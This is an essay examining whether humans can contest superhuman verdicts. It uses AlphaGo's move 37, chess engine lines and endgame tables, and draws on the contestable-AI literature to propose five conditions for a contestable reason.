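# Whether superhuman verdicts can be given reasons that humans can contest

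## What it means to contest a superhuman verdict

Computer programs now judge some kinds of question more reliably than any person. They choose better moves in Go and chess than the world champions do, and in mathematics they find proofs that specialists had missed. A verdict, as used here, is a judgement that something is true or that someone should do something. It is superhuman when the system that produces it is more reliable than the best humans on that kind of question overall, though the system can still be wrong in a particular case. To contest a verdict is to test the reasons for it, with a real chance of exposing a mistake and getting the verdict changed. People routinely contest each other's verdicts in courtrooms and hospitals, but it is less clear that they can contest the verdicts of a system that judges better than they do.

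This section examines what a doubter can do about three superhuman verdicts. The first is a move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016, the 37th of its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol, which commentators thought no human would have played. The second is a chess program's evaluation of a position as +1.4, which means that White is better by rather more than a pawn. The third is a machine's proof of a theorem, several thousand lines long and written in a formal language that another program can check.

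Someone who doubts the Go move can look at the program's estimated chance of winning and the continuation it expects, or play on from that position against the program. She will probably lose, but that won't show the move was good, because she would have lost even if it had been poor. The chess player can test her objection more directly. She enters the reply she thinks spoils White's advantage, and either the program shows a line that wins a rook against it, which she can follow on a board, or its evaluation falls. The mathematician can run the checking program on her own computer without trusting the machine that found the proof or understanding any of the proof. Afterwards, she may have no better idea why the theorem is true.

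### How the systems reach their verdicts

Go is a game for two players who take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. It has far more possible positions than the observable universe has atoms, so no program can work through them all. AlphaGo instead combined a search with neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers set during training.

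The policy network narrows the choice of moves by giving each move in a position a probability. DeepMind first trained it on human games to predict what a strong player would do, then trained a second version by playing it against earlier copies of itself. The value network, which learned from games of self-play, estimates who will win from a given position and expresses this as a single number. Monte Carlo tree search uses both networks. It follows thousands of promising sequences of moves and replies, and scores the position at the end of each by mixing the value network's estimate with the result of a fast, crude playout to the end of the game. Each score counts towards the average for the move that started the sequence.

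At every point the search looks next into the move with the highest sum

Q(a) + c · P(a) / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average score of move *a* so far, P(a) is the policy network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has already visited it, and c is a factor common to all the candidates. A move with a probability of 0.30 starts with thirty times the bonus of a move with 0.01. After 29 visits to the first the two bonuses are equal, and from then on the averages count for more and more. When time runs out, the program plays the move that the search has visited most. A move that looks very unlikely to the policy network can therefore win out if the sequences behind it keep scoring well, and *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), a blog post on the workings of the system, infers that this is what happened with move 37.

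AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone, did not use playouts, and merged the network that suggested moves with the one that judged them. Park (2022), in *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable*, examines the suspicion that this merger made the program's choices harder to understand, because the two jobs are no longer separate. He concedes that nobody has proved the older version more explainable. Either way, a player can get little information from such a program. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, two writers on Go whom Park quotes, list an estimated winning probability, perhaps an estimated score, and the best line of play found. They add that a perfect player would give only 0, 50 or 100 per cent. An estimate of 62 per cent therefore partly reflects what the program has not worked out, and one lost game does not refute it.

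Chess programs also combine an evaluation with a search, and most of them examine many more positions. A proof assistant, such as Lean, reads a proof written in a formal language and checks that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, without estimating anything. If any step fails, it rejects the proof, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### Four things that people call the reason

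Ask for the reason behind AlphaGo's 37th move and at least four sorts of answer are on offer.

A Go program chooses its move by arithmetic on the positions of the stones, the network's weights and the number of times its search visited each candidate move. Someone could read the full log of that calculation without learning whether the move was good. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) borrows a distinction from moral philosophy that applies here, between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In the paper's example, a man gives blood because he fears he has a contagious disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. His fear explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk. According to the paper, American appeal courts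 already use this distinction. The appeal judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and does not ask what really moved her, except in cases such as bribery.

A track record is a system's past rate of success. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, treat it as part of the case for using a model at all. Experts establish it by induction from many decisions, without needing to examine how the model works. A track record can be an excellent reason for trust. Babic and colleagues mention paracetamol, which patients have relied on for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. But if a system gets 95 of 100 verdicts right, that record supports the five wrong verdicts as much as the right ones.

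An explanation aims at understanding. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, define it as an account of the process that led to a decision. Their example is a refused loan. A method called SHAP, which divides a model's score among its inputs, splits the applicant's risk score of 0.8 into a base of 0.4, plus 0.2 for low income, plus 0.3 for recent defaults, minus 0.1 for a steady job. An applicant can follow this breakdown, but it doesn't show whether 0.3 is the right weight for two defaults. Babic and colleagues doubt that such methods even report the cause of a decision, because the methods build a simpler model afterwards and describe that one. A Go teacher can also help people understand a move by saying that it gives up territory at the side for influence in the centre, even if the teacher knows nothing about networks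 or searches.

A justification supports a verdict with reasons that other people can test. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, researchers at the French institute Inria, hold that an explanation describes the system from within, whereas a justification appeals to a standard outside it, such as a law or an ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues, who report this view, think a justification doesn't need an outside standard. They consider it successful if the person affected can endorse the decision through reasoned deliberation, even if the decision goes against her. That seems a sensible aim for university admissions, their case study, but it is too weak for a chess evaluation or a theorem, because people sincerely accept bad arguments, especially from a source that is usually right. In those cases, the argument should have to survive an honest attempt to refute it.

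### Five conditions on a contestable reason

Whether a doubter can contest a verdict by way of the reasons for it depends on five things.

1. The reason bears on this verdict, and not only on the system in general.
2. It uses terms that the challenger has or can learn.
3. The challenger can afford to check it.
4. The check would probably fail if the verdict were wrong.
5. A successful objection changes the verdict.

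This list is a working analysis that no single author gives in this form, though most of its parts have a source in the literature on contestable AI. That literature developed around loans, hiring and other decisions about individuals. The systems it covers need not outperform people at anything, so some of what follows has been adapted for superhuman ones.

Showing that an error bears on a particular verdict is harder than it looks. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, imagine a rejected loan applicant who is given an explanation from LIME, a method that fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one case. According to the formula, asking for a larger loan would have raised her chance of approval. This seems absurd, so suppose that it does reveal an error. They prove that even then it establishes only that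 the model's estimates are wrong somewhere among applicants with similar figures. Her own refusal may still be correct. Since most models err somewhere, this gives her almost no grounds for objecting. Similarly, showing that a chess program misjudges blocked positions does not help a player dispute its verdict on an open one.

A player can argue with "The knight attacks the king and the queen at once", which a beginner can learn to understand in an afternoon, but not with a list of activations inside a value network. Huang and Grote assume the challenger is a layperson but allow experts to help her interpret what she receives. In *Contestable AI by Design*, a review of work on how to build systems that people can challenge, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) want the appeal procedure itself to teach people enough to frame their case. Teaching may have limits, however. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen,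 in the passage that Park quotes, say that a Go program's best line helps a human most when she could have conceived the idea herself and lacked only a key move later in the sequence. They think the program's choice more often rests on a judgement of the whole board that is difficult to put in human terms.

Contesting a verdict can take too much work even for a challenger who has everything else they need. Huang and Grote discuss counterfactual explanations, statements of the form "if this fact about you had been different, you would have got the interview". Producing one such statement takes little work, but a candidate who suspects discrimination may need many. A hiring model might treat a candidate no differently for being white, or for being a man, and still favour white men, so the candidate has to test combinations of features as well. Counting each feature alone, two suspect features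 give three combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. Giving reasons can also take too much work. In the French university admissions that Tajouri and colleagues studied, heads of programmes who receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons within a short period send out standard replies. A formal proof takes unusually little work to check, since a computer may verify in minutes what would take a referee months to read.

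The fourth condition matters most when the system is superhuman, because the verdict was probably right before anyone checked it. Suppose that 95 verdicts in 100 are right and that right verdicts always pass the check. If wrong verdicts pass half the time, a pass lowers the chance of error from 5 per cent to about 2.6. If they pass nineteen times in twenty, a pass lowers it only to about 4.8, and the challenger gains almost nothing from the check. Playing on against a Go program is a check of this useless kind, and so is reading a fluent commentary on the move if the same commentator could have written an equally fluent one for a blunder.

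Freiesleben and colleagues describe a check whose strength they can quantify. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and other choices would have produced different models that fit the data equally well. Suppose they train 100 such models, and 70 refuse a given applicant while 30 accept her. Whichever answer the data warrant, the models that gave the other answer are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least about a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. This is a serious objection to a refusal unless the lender has good grounds for preferring its own model. But agreement among the models doesn't show that a refusal is correct, because even if all 100 agree and the minimum error rate is therefore zero, they may share a mistake learned from the same data.

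Finally, a successful objection must be able to change the verdict. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and their definition of contestability requires only the former. That is too little for a superhuman verdict, because the review may consist of running the same program again, which will usually return the same answer, or of asking an official who knows only what the program told her. Alfrink and colleagues make the second point about the "human in the loop", the person who signs off on automated decisions. They argue that she is a safeguard only if she has the authority to change those decisions and information of her own. Fields differ widely in how much an objection can change. A counterexample disproves a supposed theorem without anyone's permission. A spectator who refuted AlphaGo's move could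 not have changed the move itself, although she could have changed what players later believed about it.

### Explaining and contesting come apart

Schmude et al. (2025) distinguish explainability, which helps people understand a decision, from contestability, which lets them challenge and appeal it. People can have either one without the other, though the European debate about a "right to explanation" for automated decisions has often assumed that explainability provides contestability.

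Understanding a verdict may not help someone contest it. The applicant with the SHAP figures knows what moved her score but cannot tell whether it moved by the right amount. French applicants are in a similar position with Parcoursup, the national admissions platform. Tajouri and colleagues find that the ministry offers technical help with the platform and its matching algorithm, while rejected students want to know why good grades did not get them in. An explanation can also reveal a difference in treatment that seems odd but is justified. Freiesleben and colleagues describe two nearly identical loan applicants, one aged 17 and the other 18, who get opposite answers. The difference is reasonable because minors generally cannot sign loan contracts.

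Someone can also contest a verdict successfully without understanding how it was reached. If a detection program flags a student's essay as cheating, she can produce her drafts, her handwritten notes and the essay's version history. A borrower can show that the court judgment on her file belongs to another person with the same name. For this reason, Huang and Grote define contestability in terms of information rather than explanation. They count a model's uncertainty about a case as useful information, although it explains nothing.

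In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers of positive whole numbers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Lander and Parkin used a computer to find four that do: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anybody with a calculator can confirm that Euler was wrong, but the equation doesn't show why. The equation is a certificate, which means that checking it by a fixed procedure settles the question, no matter who produced it or how.

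These examples also show that the loan literature applies only partly to superhuman verdicts. The student and the borrower win because they know something about their own lives that the model lacks. Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as grounds for reversal, and two of them, false entries and omitted relevant facts, are of this sort. In Go and chess, both sides see the whole board, so there are no false entries to correct and no missing facts that bear on which move is best. Only the third kind of evidence, disagreement among equally well-supported models, applies directly to games. In mathematics, a formal statement that doesn't match the theorem the mathematician had in mind is similar to a false entry. Otherwise, someone contesting a superhuman verdict has to find her reasons in the same material that the system has already judged better than she can.

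If she finds none, the next question is whether the people who act on the verdict are answerable for it. Answerability is the obligation to give reasons to others who can question them, judge them and impose consequences. This definition follows Reuben Binns's *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, in which a decision-maker owes the people it affects a justification and may face a sanction if they find it inadequate. A bank that refuses a loan because of a model's output is answerable in this sense, as is a hospital that follows a program's advice against that of its own doctors. If either can offer only the system's track record, the person affected has a reason to trust the system in general but none that she could test in her own case. The remaining questions are when a superhuman verdict has reasons that meet the five conditions and, when it has none, what the people who rely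 on it can still be made to answer for.

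## Judgement without statable reasons in AlphaGo's move 37

On 10 March 2016, about an hour into the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in Seoul, the program's human assistant placed a black stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, which gives the opponent a little territory there. In return, the attacker gains influence, a hold on the surrounding area that may become territory later. Players usually make the move one line lower. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, a retelling by Go teachers, explains that on the fifth line it seemed to give White territory rather than limit it. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest grade commentating in English, thought someone had transmitted the move wrongly, according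 to an eyewitness account, *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*.

Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying, according to Dean (2026) in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, while *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* puts the time at 15 minutes. Lee lost after nearly five hours of play. The American Go E-Journal reported that AlphaGo had been confident of winning since the middle of the game, when the professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead.

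Move 37 has since become a legend. In the usual version, which DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis gives in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), the move proved decisive, and about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

### How unlikely the move was

Google, which owns DeepMind, announced after the match that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, traces the figure to the policy network that DeepMind trained on about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server. The figure is therefore an estimate of how often such players would choose the move, not a measure of how good it is. On its own, that network won only 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, an older program without deep learning. No one could have confirmed the figure by counting, because the position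 had probably never occurred before. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, said in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that no experienced human would ever have played the move, which is a stronger claim than the figure supports.

The low probability did affect AlphaGo's search, because it gave the shoulder hit a tiny starting bonus. A rival move with a probability of 0.30 would need about 3,000 visits before its bonus fell to the same level.

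KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, gives move 37 a much higher initial probability. David Wu, its main developer, reported in an online discussion of the move that a recent KataGo network gives it about 25 per cent before any search. The two programs' figures don't conflict, because AlphaGo's policy network predicted what people would play, while KataGo's network has learned from an enormous number of games against itself which moves tend to turn out well. Move 37 is one of the first moves such a network proposes, although hardly any human would have chosen it in 2016.

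### How much the move mattered

Wu also disputes that move 37 decided the game. KataGo's evaluation hardly changes over the move and those just before and after it. Black had other options that were about as good, and Lee's reply was sound. An earlier KataGo analysis, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), supports this view. It found that the program would have made another exchange first and then played the same move.

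The steady evaluation by itself is weak evidence against the legend that move 37 was decisive. An accurate evaluation already reflects the best available move, so even a brilliant move leaves it unchanged, and only mistakes shift it. A better test is whether Black had other moves that were about as good. If so, AlphaGo did not need move 37 to win.

KataGo can be wrong too. *Analyzing KataGo*, a thesis that tested the program on endgames with known perfect solutions, reports that it succeeded in 90.8 per cent of its matches against an exact solver. Wu says Go programs are weakest at calculation, which these endgames require, and strongest at general judgement, which move 37 required. Even so, small differences in how a program rates moves deserve little trust. Spight, in *On the accuracy of winrates*, advises users of another program, at one particular setting, not to worry about supposed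 errors of less than 3 per cent. KataGo's analysis therefore supports the view that move 37 was one of several good moves, but doesn't show which was best.

*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that a second AlphaGo, trained the same way, might never have learned the move's value, since chance affected which games the program played against itself. But KataGo, which other people trained separately, arrived at the same point on the board, which makes it less likely that the move was a fluke.

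### Wu's argument that the reasons cannot be put into words

Someone who wanted to understand the move offered up to $100 for an excellent written explanation. Wu replied that such an explanation is probably not available in any practical form.

According to Wu, no group of stones lives or dies because of the move in the next few turns, and a player can readily see the plausible continuations and the shapes they produce. It is harder to judge whether those shapes will be good to have over the next 50 to 100 moves, given everything else on the board. Neither a person nor a program can settle that by working through the possibilities, so someone plays the shoulder hit only if they already prefer the positions it leads to. KataGo's network rates those positions more highly than professionals did in 2016. If professionals have since come to prefer them too, Wu thinks this came mostly from practice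 and feedback rather than from reasons they could state. He doubts that an explanation in words would be "real" rather than one that merely stops people asking.

As Wu says, none of this is unique to machines. A top professional finds moves that suit one particular position and that strong amateurs would not consider. Hassabis, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, says leading players often explain that they chose a move because it "felt right". But other professionals of similar strength can disagree with a colleague's move with some authority, whereas no human judge was as strong as AlphaGo when it played the shoulder hit.

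Go teachers have nevertheless offered reasons. On the day of the game, Kierulf (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo Don't Care* that the shoulder hit made two unusual earlier black moves, 15 and 29, work together, and that Black ended up with ten points of territory there. Go Magic adds that the stone linked distant parts of the board and helped several weak groups. These remarks may well be true, but a commentator could say much the same about a shoulder hit one point away, or about the same move on a board where it was a mistake.

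The person who asked for the explanation suggested a way to tell the difference. After studying the explanation, he hoped to be able to look at a series of similar boards, pick out those where a similar move would be good, and say why. A teacher could prepare such a test. If she claims that the stone works because it helps a weak black group, she can strengthen that group, run KataGo again, and see whether it still favors the move as strongly. If a reason keeps predicting the program's choices on altered boards, there are some grounds for believing it. If Wu is right, no reason short enough to learn will keep predicting them for long, because small changes elsewhere on the board alter the choice.

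Some verdicts about whole positions have reasons that humans can contest. DeepMind's match commentary, *Challenge Match*, includes an argument by the veteran Chinese professional Nie Weiping about the opening of the fifth game. After move 26, AlphaGo had put its own chance of winning at 56 per cent. Nie asked players to imagine the board without four of the white stones and four corresponding black ones. Removing these exchanges, which roughly cancel, makes it easier to see whether the remaining stones stand on useful points. He concluded that the position favoured White and that AlphaGo had judged correctly. A sceptic could deny, for instance, that those eight stones cancel.

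DeepMind could also explain one of AlphaGo's best-known novelties, an early invasion of the corner. The textbook sequence secures the corner but gives the opponent too much influence outside. AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges, so it kept the territory and gave away less influence. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* gives this explanation but also says that influence "cannot be measured exactly". It describes what Black gains and gives up, but relies on the value network's estimate of which is worth more.

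Wu's argument is most convincing about that last step. People can give reasons for and against the shoulder hit, but they cannot say why the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it on this board. In a position with several good moves, the verdict depends almost entirely on that comparison. Positional judgements do sometimes have statable reasons, since Nie gave one.

### Whether more study or another design would help

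Wu's questioner hoped that any strategy an AI finds could be explained, at least in principle, to someone with enough time to study. He gave the example of Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method that a beginner can roughly grasp from a half-hour video. The example may mislead, because Grover's algorithm rests on a short argument that its discoverer wrote down and a teacher can simplify. A network's ranking of Go positions condenses the results of millions of games, and there may be no short argument underneath. Wu has not proved that there is none. His judgement rests on long experience of studying games with Go programs, although he describes himself as a mid-level amateur player, an expert but not a master.

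Players can still acquire the preference through study, and they have learned a lot from Go programs since 2016. But a professional who has come to like fifth-line shoulder hits is in the position Wu describes, able to make the judgement but not to give its grounds. Even she will still be surprised by new moves. Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, spends more than ten hours a day with Go programs, and after a game against KataGo in July 2026 he said that its third move had been completely unexpected, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报.

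Park looks for reasons in the design of the program instead. He compares AlphaGo's policy network to a scientist who proposes hypotheses, which philosophers call abduction, and its value network to one who picks the best available explanation. In a game against Fan Hui in 2015, the policy network gave a natural-looking move a probability of 60 per cent and an invasion of the corner 35 per cent. The value network rated the invasion highest, at 54 per cent, and the natural move very low. Because the networks are separate, an onlooker can at least see which move looked normal and which was rated better.

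DeepMind later merged the networks. In its own comparison, this slightly reduced the program's accuracy at predicting moves but raised its playing strength by about 600 Elo points, a lead with which a player should score about 97 per cent of the points. Park does not think the merger removed abduction from the program, but he treats the lost accuracy as some loss of explainability and wants researchers to consider separating the networks again. He accepts that this is still a sketch. However, the AlphaGo that played move 37 already had separate networks. Their outputs show that hardly any strong human would have chosen the move and that the program estimated its chances after it as good, but they do not explain why the resulting positions were good for Black.

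Park also treats a move in Go as an argument with some of its premises left out, and this idea is more useful here. The missing premise of move 37 is that the positions it leads to favour Black, and a doubter needs support for it that she can test.

### What could count as a reason for the move

The table applies the five conditions for a contestable reason to the kinds of support that people have offered, or could offer, for the shoulder hit.

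| Support offered | Bears on this move | In terms a player knows | Affordable to check | Would expose a bad move | Objection could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample lines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the flaw is tactical | Yes, if she finds such a flaw |
| Win rates | Yes | The number, but not its basis | Yes | Large errors only | Yes, if a stronger program disagrees |
| Later games with similar moves | Indirectly | Yes | Slowly | Weakly | Gradually |
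| AlphaGo's victory | Barely | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Sample lines look like the best candidate for reasons that humans can contest, since a player can follow them move by move and try her own replies. In a sharp position, where one wrong step loses a group of stones, a line can end in a capture that anyone can see. But the lines after move 37 end in quiet positions that someone must judge in turn. If the player thinks Black stands worse at the end of a line, the program can only extend the line or produce another number, and she still has no stated reason to contest.

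Park suggests that AlphaGo could explain a move to a human opponent with a graph of its winning chances. He rightly adds that an explanation is always for somebody, and a graph may be enough for a player who only wants to know when the game slipped away. For someone who doubts the move, the graph only restates the verdict in numbers. She can compare it with a different program's estimate, which can expose gross errors, but agreement is less reassuring because the programs may share a mistake, as the loan models might. So far, only such comparisons have changed informed opinion about move 37, which lost its reputation as the decisive move because of stronger programs rather than a human refutation.

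If professionals adopt fifth-line shoulder hits in later games and do well, the old rule against them was too strict. That does not settle whether move 37 was right in this game, because its value depends heavily on the rest of the board.

### Why winning does not vindicate the move

Hassabis's argument about the stone's position a hundred moves later has the same weakness as Kierulf's about ten points of territory. Both players spent those hundred moves playing around the stone. If AlphaGo had put it somewhere else, they would have played differently, and it might have looked just as well placed by the end. To show that the stone won the game, someone would have to compare this game with those that would have followed from Black's other good moves.

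The game's result is almost as uninformative. Suppose that AlphaGo would have won 80 games in 100 against Lee after its best move and 77 after the shoulder hit. A win would then be only about 1.04 times as likely after the best move, so a single win hardly helps to tell whether the shoulder hit was the best move or a slight mistake. Detecting a gap of three percentage points with the usual statistical confidence would take about 3,000 games from each position. Two programs could play that many, and the results would show a doubter which move does better in this one position between players of their strength, but would not give a reason why.

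Lee's move 78 in the fourth game is a simpler example. He was losing when he played it, a wedge between black stones to which Google also assigned a 1 in 10,000 chance. AlphaGo answered badly and Lee won. Yet Go Magic reports that, according to today's programs, the move should not have worked and Black was still comfortably ahead after it. Black needed only to threaten the stone with capture from below, a reply that some commentators found at the time. Anyone who doubts this can check it by playing out the position.

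## Lines of play as reasons in chess evaluations and endgame tables

Like Go programs, chess programs give a doubter a number and a line of best play. Whether a line can serve as a reason depends largely on how it ends. Chess lines more often than Go lines end in something definite, such as checkmate or the loss of a queen, which people can recognise without judging the whole board.

### What an engine's number means

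Programmers used to measure evaluations in pawns. Stockfish, a free engine far stronger than any human player, still uses that unit, but its developers have redefined it. An evaluation of +1.0 now means White would win half the games if Stockfish played both sides. If nearly all the other games are draws, White can expect about 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 points per game. At 0.0 the two sides have equal chances and almost every game is a draw.

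The developers derived this scale from games that Stockfish played against itself at about a minute per side. They warn that the chances depend on the opponent and the time available. A club player who took over as White at +1.0 against Stockfish would still lose.

A single number also doesn't show how risky a position is. Early versions of Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on the same principles as AlphaGo Zero, counted a draw as half a win, according to the project's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020). A certain draw and a position that each side wins half the time therefore both scored 50 per cent. Since July 2019, Leela's networks have estimated wins, draws and losses separately.

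Even with that improvement, the figure is a frequency that describes how games turn out from the many positions the engine rates equally highly, so it is more like a track record than a reason for the verdict on this position.

Stockfish shows statistical estimates, such as +1.4, on the same scale as forced wins. A score of +199.50 means that it has found a way to force the game, within 25 moves, into a position already proved to be won.

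### How a doubter tests a line

The number an engine displays is its evaluation of the position at the end of a line. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black's replies lead to positions that the engine evaluates at +0.9 and −0.3. After the second, they lead to +0.4 and +0.6. Black would choose −0.3 in the first case and +0.4 in the second, so White should play the second move, and the engine displays +0.4. This procedure, called minimax, works the same way for lines of any length. Someone who disputes the +0.4 must therefore find a better move somewhere along the line or show that the engine misjudged the position at the end.

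A doubter could find a better move, because engines skip most of the alternatives. A typical position offers 20 to 40 legal moves. When Stockfish 15.1 looks 50 single moves ahead, it considers about 1.5 moves at each turn on average, which comes to 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million positions. Its developers admit that it therefore misses some short checkmates that a slower, complete search would find. A doubter can object by entering a reply that the engine skipped, which makes it start a fresh search from the resulting position.

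A short example shows how conclusive a line of play can be. Players name squares by column, a to h, and by row, 1 to 8 from White's side. White has a king on g1, a queen on c4, a knight on f7 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on b2, a rook on a8 and pawns on g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and an engine reports checkmate in three moves, starting with the knight moving to h6.

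The knight now attacks the king and no longer blocks the queen's diagonal, so the queen attacks the king too. The doubter suggests taking the knight with the g7 pawn, but that is illegal because the queen would still be attacking the king. Black has to move the king to f8 or h8. If it goes to f8, White mates by moving the queen to f7, where the knight protects it. If it goes to h8, White plays the queen to g8, right next to the king, and the doubter objects that this gives the queen away. The knight guards g8, so the king cannot take the queen and the rook has to. The knight then returns to f7 with checkmate, because Black's own rook and pawns occupy every square around the king.

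Those two lines are the complete argument. Each objection was a move, and the rules of chess determined whether it worked. The same test would have refuted the argument if Black's queen had stood on b7 instead of b2, because the queen could then have captured the knight on the last move.

To prove that White wins by force, a person needs an answer to every move Black could make. If Black has 30 replies at each of 10 moves, and White has one prepared answer to each reply, a full check covers 30¹⁰ lines, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁴. At one line per second, that would take about 19 million years. Refuting White's plan requires only one line in which the prepared answers fail, although White may be able to repair the plan by changing an earlier move.

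This asymmetry makes lines practical to contest. The doubter tries only the replies she believes in, not all 30. The drawback is that a flawed plan may survive her objections. If exactly one of the 30 first replies refutes the plan and she tries five at random, she has a one-in-six chance of finding it. A strong player chooses much better than that, but the replies that people overlook are the ones a superhuman opponent might find. Once the engine has refuted her five replies, she knows that those objections were wrong, but she has weaker evidence that the verdict was right.

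### Lines that end in another number

The same procedure achieves much less in a quiet position. One well-known line of the Spanish Opening runs 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Bxc6 dxc6 5.O-O f6 6.d4 exd4 7.Nxd4 c5 8.Nb3 Qxd1 9.Rxd1. The queens are off the board and each side has seven pawns. White has four pawns against three on the king's side, which may eventually give White a pawn that nothing can stop. Black has an extra pawn on the queen's side, but two of Black's pawns there stand one behind the other, which makes the advantage harder to use. In return, Black has two bishops to White's one.

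Suppose an engine gives this position +0.2, but a player prefers Black because of the bishops. She proposes moving a bishop to g4, where it attacks White's rook. White blocks the attack with a pawn on f3, the bishop retreats to e6, and a few sensible moves later the engine shows +0.2 again, with neither side having gained anything. When she asks why White is better in the new position, the engine gives her another line ending in another number. These lines don't explain how the engine weighs the pawns against the bishops, and AlphaGo's shoulder hit was left unexplained in the same way.

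A player and an engine can also disagree about who stands better while expecting the same result, because +0.2 and −0.2 are both close to a near-certain draw on Stockfish's scale. They may therefore have less to argue about than it seems.

Even world champions and their analysts can take decades to settle a position by exchanging lines of play. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black's only drawing move was to retreat the bishop to h1. Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess site, reports that it took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, but anyone can now look up the answer.

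### Endgame tables

An endgame table lists every position with a given set of pieces and the result of each with perfect play. *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) describes how Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built an early one, for king and queen against king and rook. A program generated all 1.9 million positions and marked those that were already checkmate with a 0. It then took back one move from each of these and marked the resulting positions with a 1, since the player to move could mate at once. Next it looked for positions in which every legal move led to a 1, and marked them with a 2. It repeated these steps until it could mark no more positions. Over 1.7 million positions received a number. The rest were not wins for the queen, and most were draws.

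The method involves no estimates, and a sceptic can check any entry against its neighbours. A position marked 7 must have a move to one marked 6, every move from the position marked 6 must lead to a win in 5 or fewer, and so on down to checkmate. If all the entries are consistent in this way, every win they record is real.

Tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. In the longest known seven-piece win, found in 2012, White needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence. That figure is slightly inflated. In ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), the physicist Marc Bourzutschky explains that White spends the first six moves turning a pawn into a knight, and the real difficulty begins after that. He prefers to count the moves until White mates, captures a piece or promotes a pawn while keeping a winning position.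 The seven-piece record by that measure is 517. He found an eight-piece position without pawns that takes 584, the longest known, although many researchers had expected a win of more than 1,000 moves.

Lichess has offered tables for about 1.3 per cent of eight-piece positions since 2025, and says it does not expect a complete set soon. The longest wins are also wins only in theory, because under tournament rules a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

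Strong players understand little of such play. In ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*, Friedel describes visiting Kasparov, who was preparing for a world championship with four leading analysts. Friedel showed them two positions from the middle of a win lasting over 200 moves. White needed eight exact moves to get from one to the other, and any mistake would have allowed a draw. He asked which position came first. After a few minutes, they all said it was impossible to tell. The story is an anecdote, but in it five strong players could not see what White had gained in eight perfect moves, and nobody can describe a plan without knowing that.

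A doubter can contest any of the 549 moves by proposing any reply to it, and the endgame table gives the exact result. If she asks why White's king went to one square rather than another, the answer may be that the other square allows a draw. She can follow the proof of that to the end too, but she never learns what the move was for.

A table also evaluates moves only by their result. Thompson told Friedel that his program did not try to win drawn positions. In one position long known to be a draw, it might exchange its queen for the rook at any stage, because the result would be the same. A human opponent might well have made a mistake if the queen had stayed on the board.

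### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, saw the problem in 1977, when Thompson brought his table to a congress in Toronto. Masters expect to win with queen against rook, but two international masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to beat the table's defence. They wanted to know the main ideas behind it. Michie replied that they could not learn these from the program or from Thompson, because the table contains no ideas or goals and the program "has no conceptual interface" (quoted in van Emden and Vellino, *From Chinese Room to Human Window*).

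Michie placed the possible programs for such an ending on a scale. The table is at one end and does no calculation. A person could print it like a telephone directory and play perfectly by looking up each move, without understanding any of them. The program at the other end is short, contains only the rules of chess, and searches every line to its conclusion. Its method is easy to understand, but the search is too long for a person to do in their head. Programs between the two use rules, for example by splitting the ending into stages such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Michie's "human window" is the part of the scale where a person can both understand the method and carry it out.

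The rules of chess, together with the instruction to search everything, give a short and correct account of the 549-move win. But there may be no short and correct account that a person could use.

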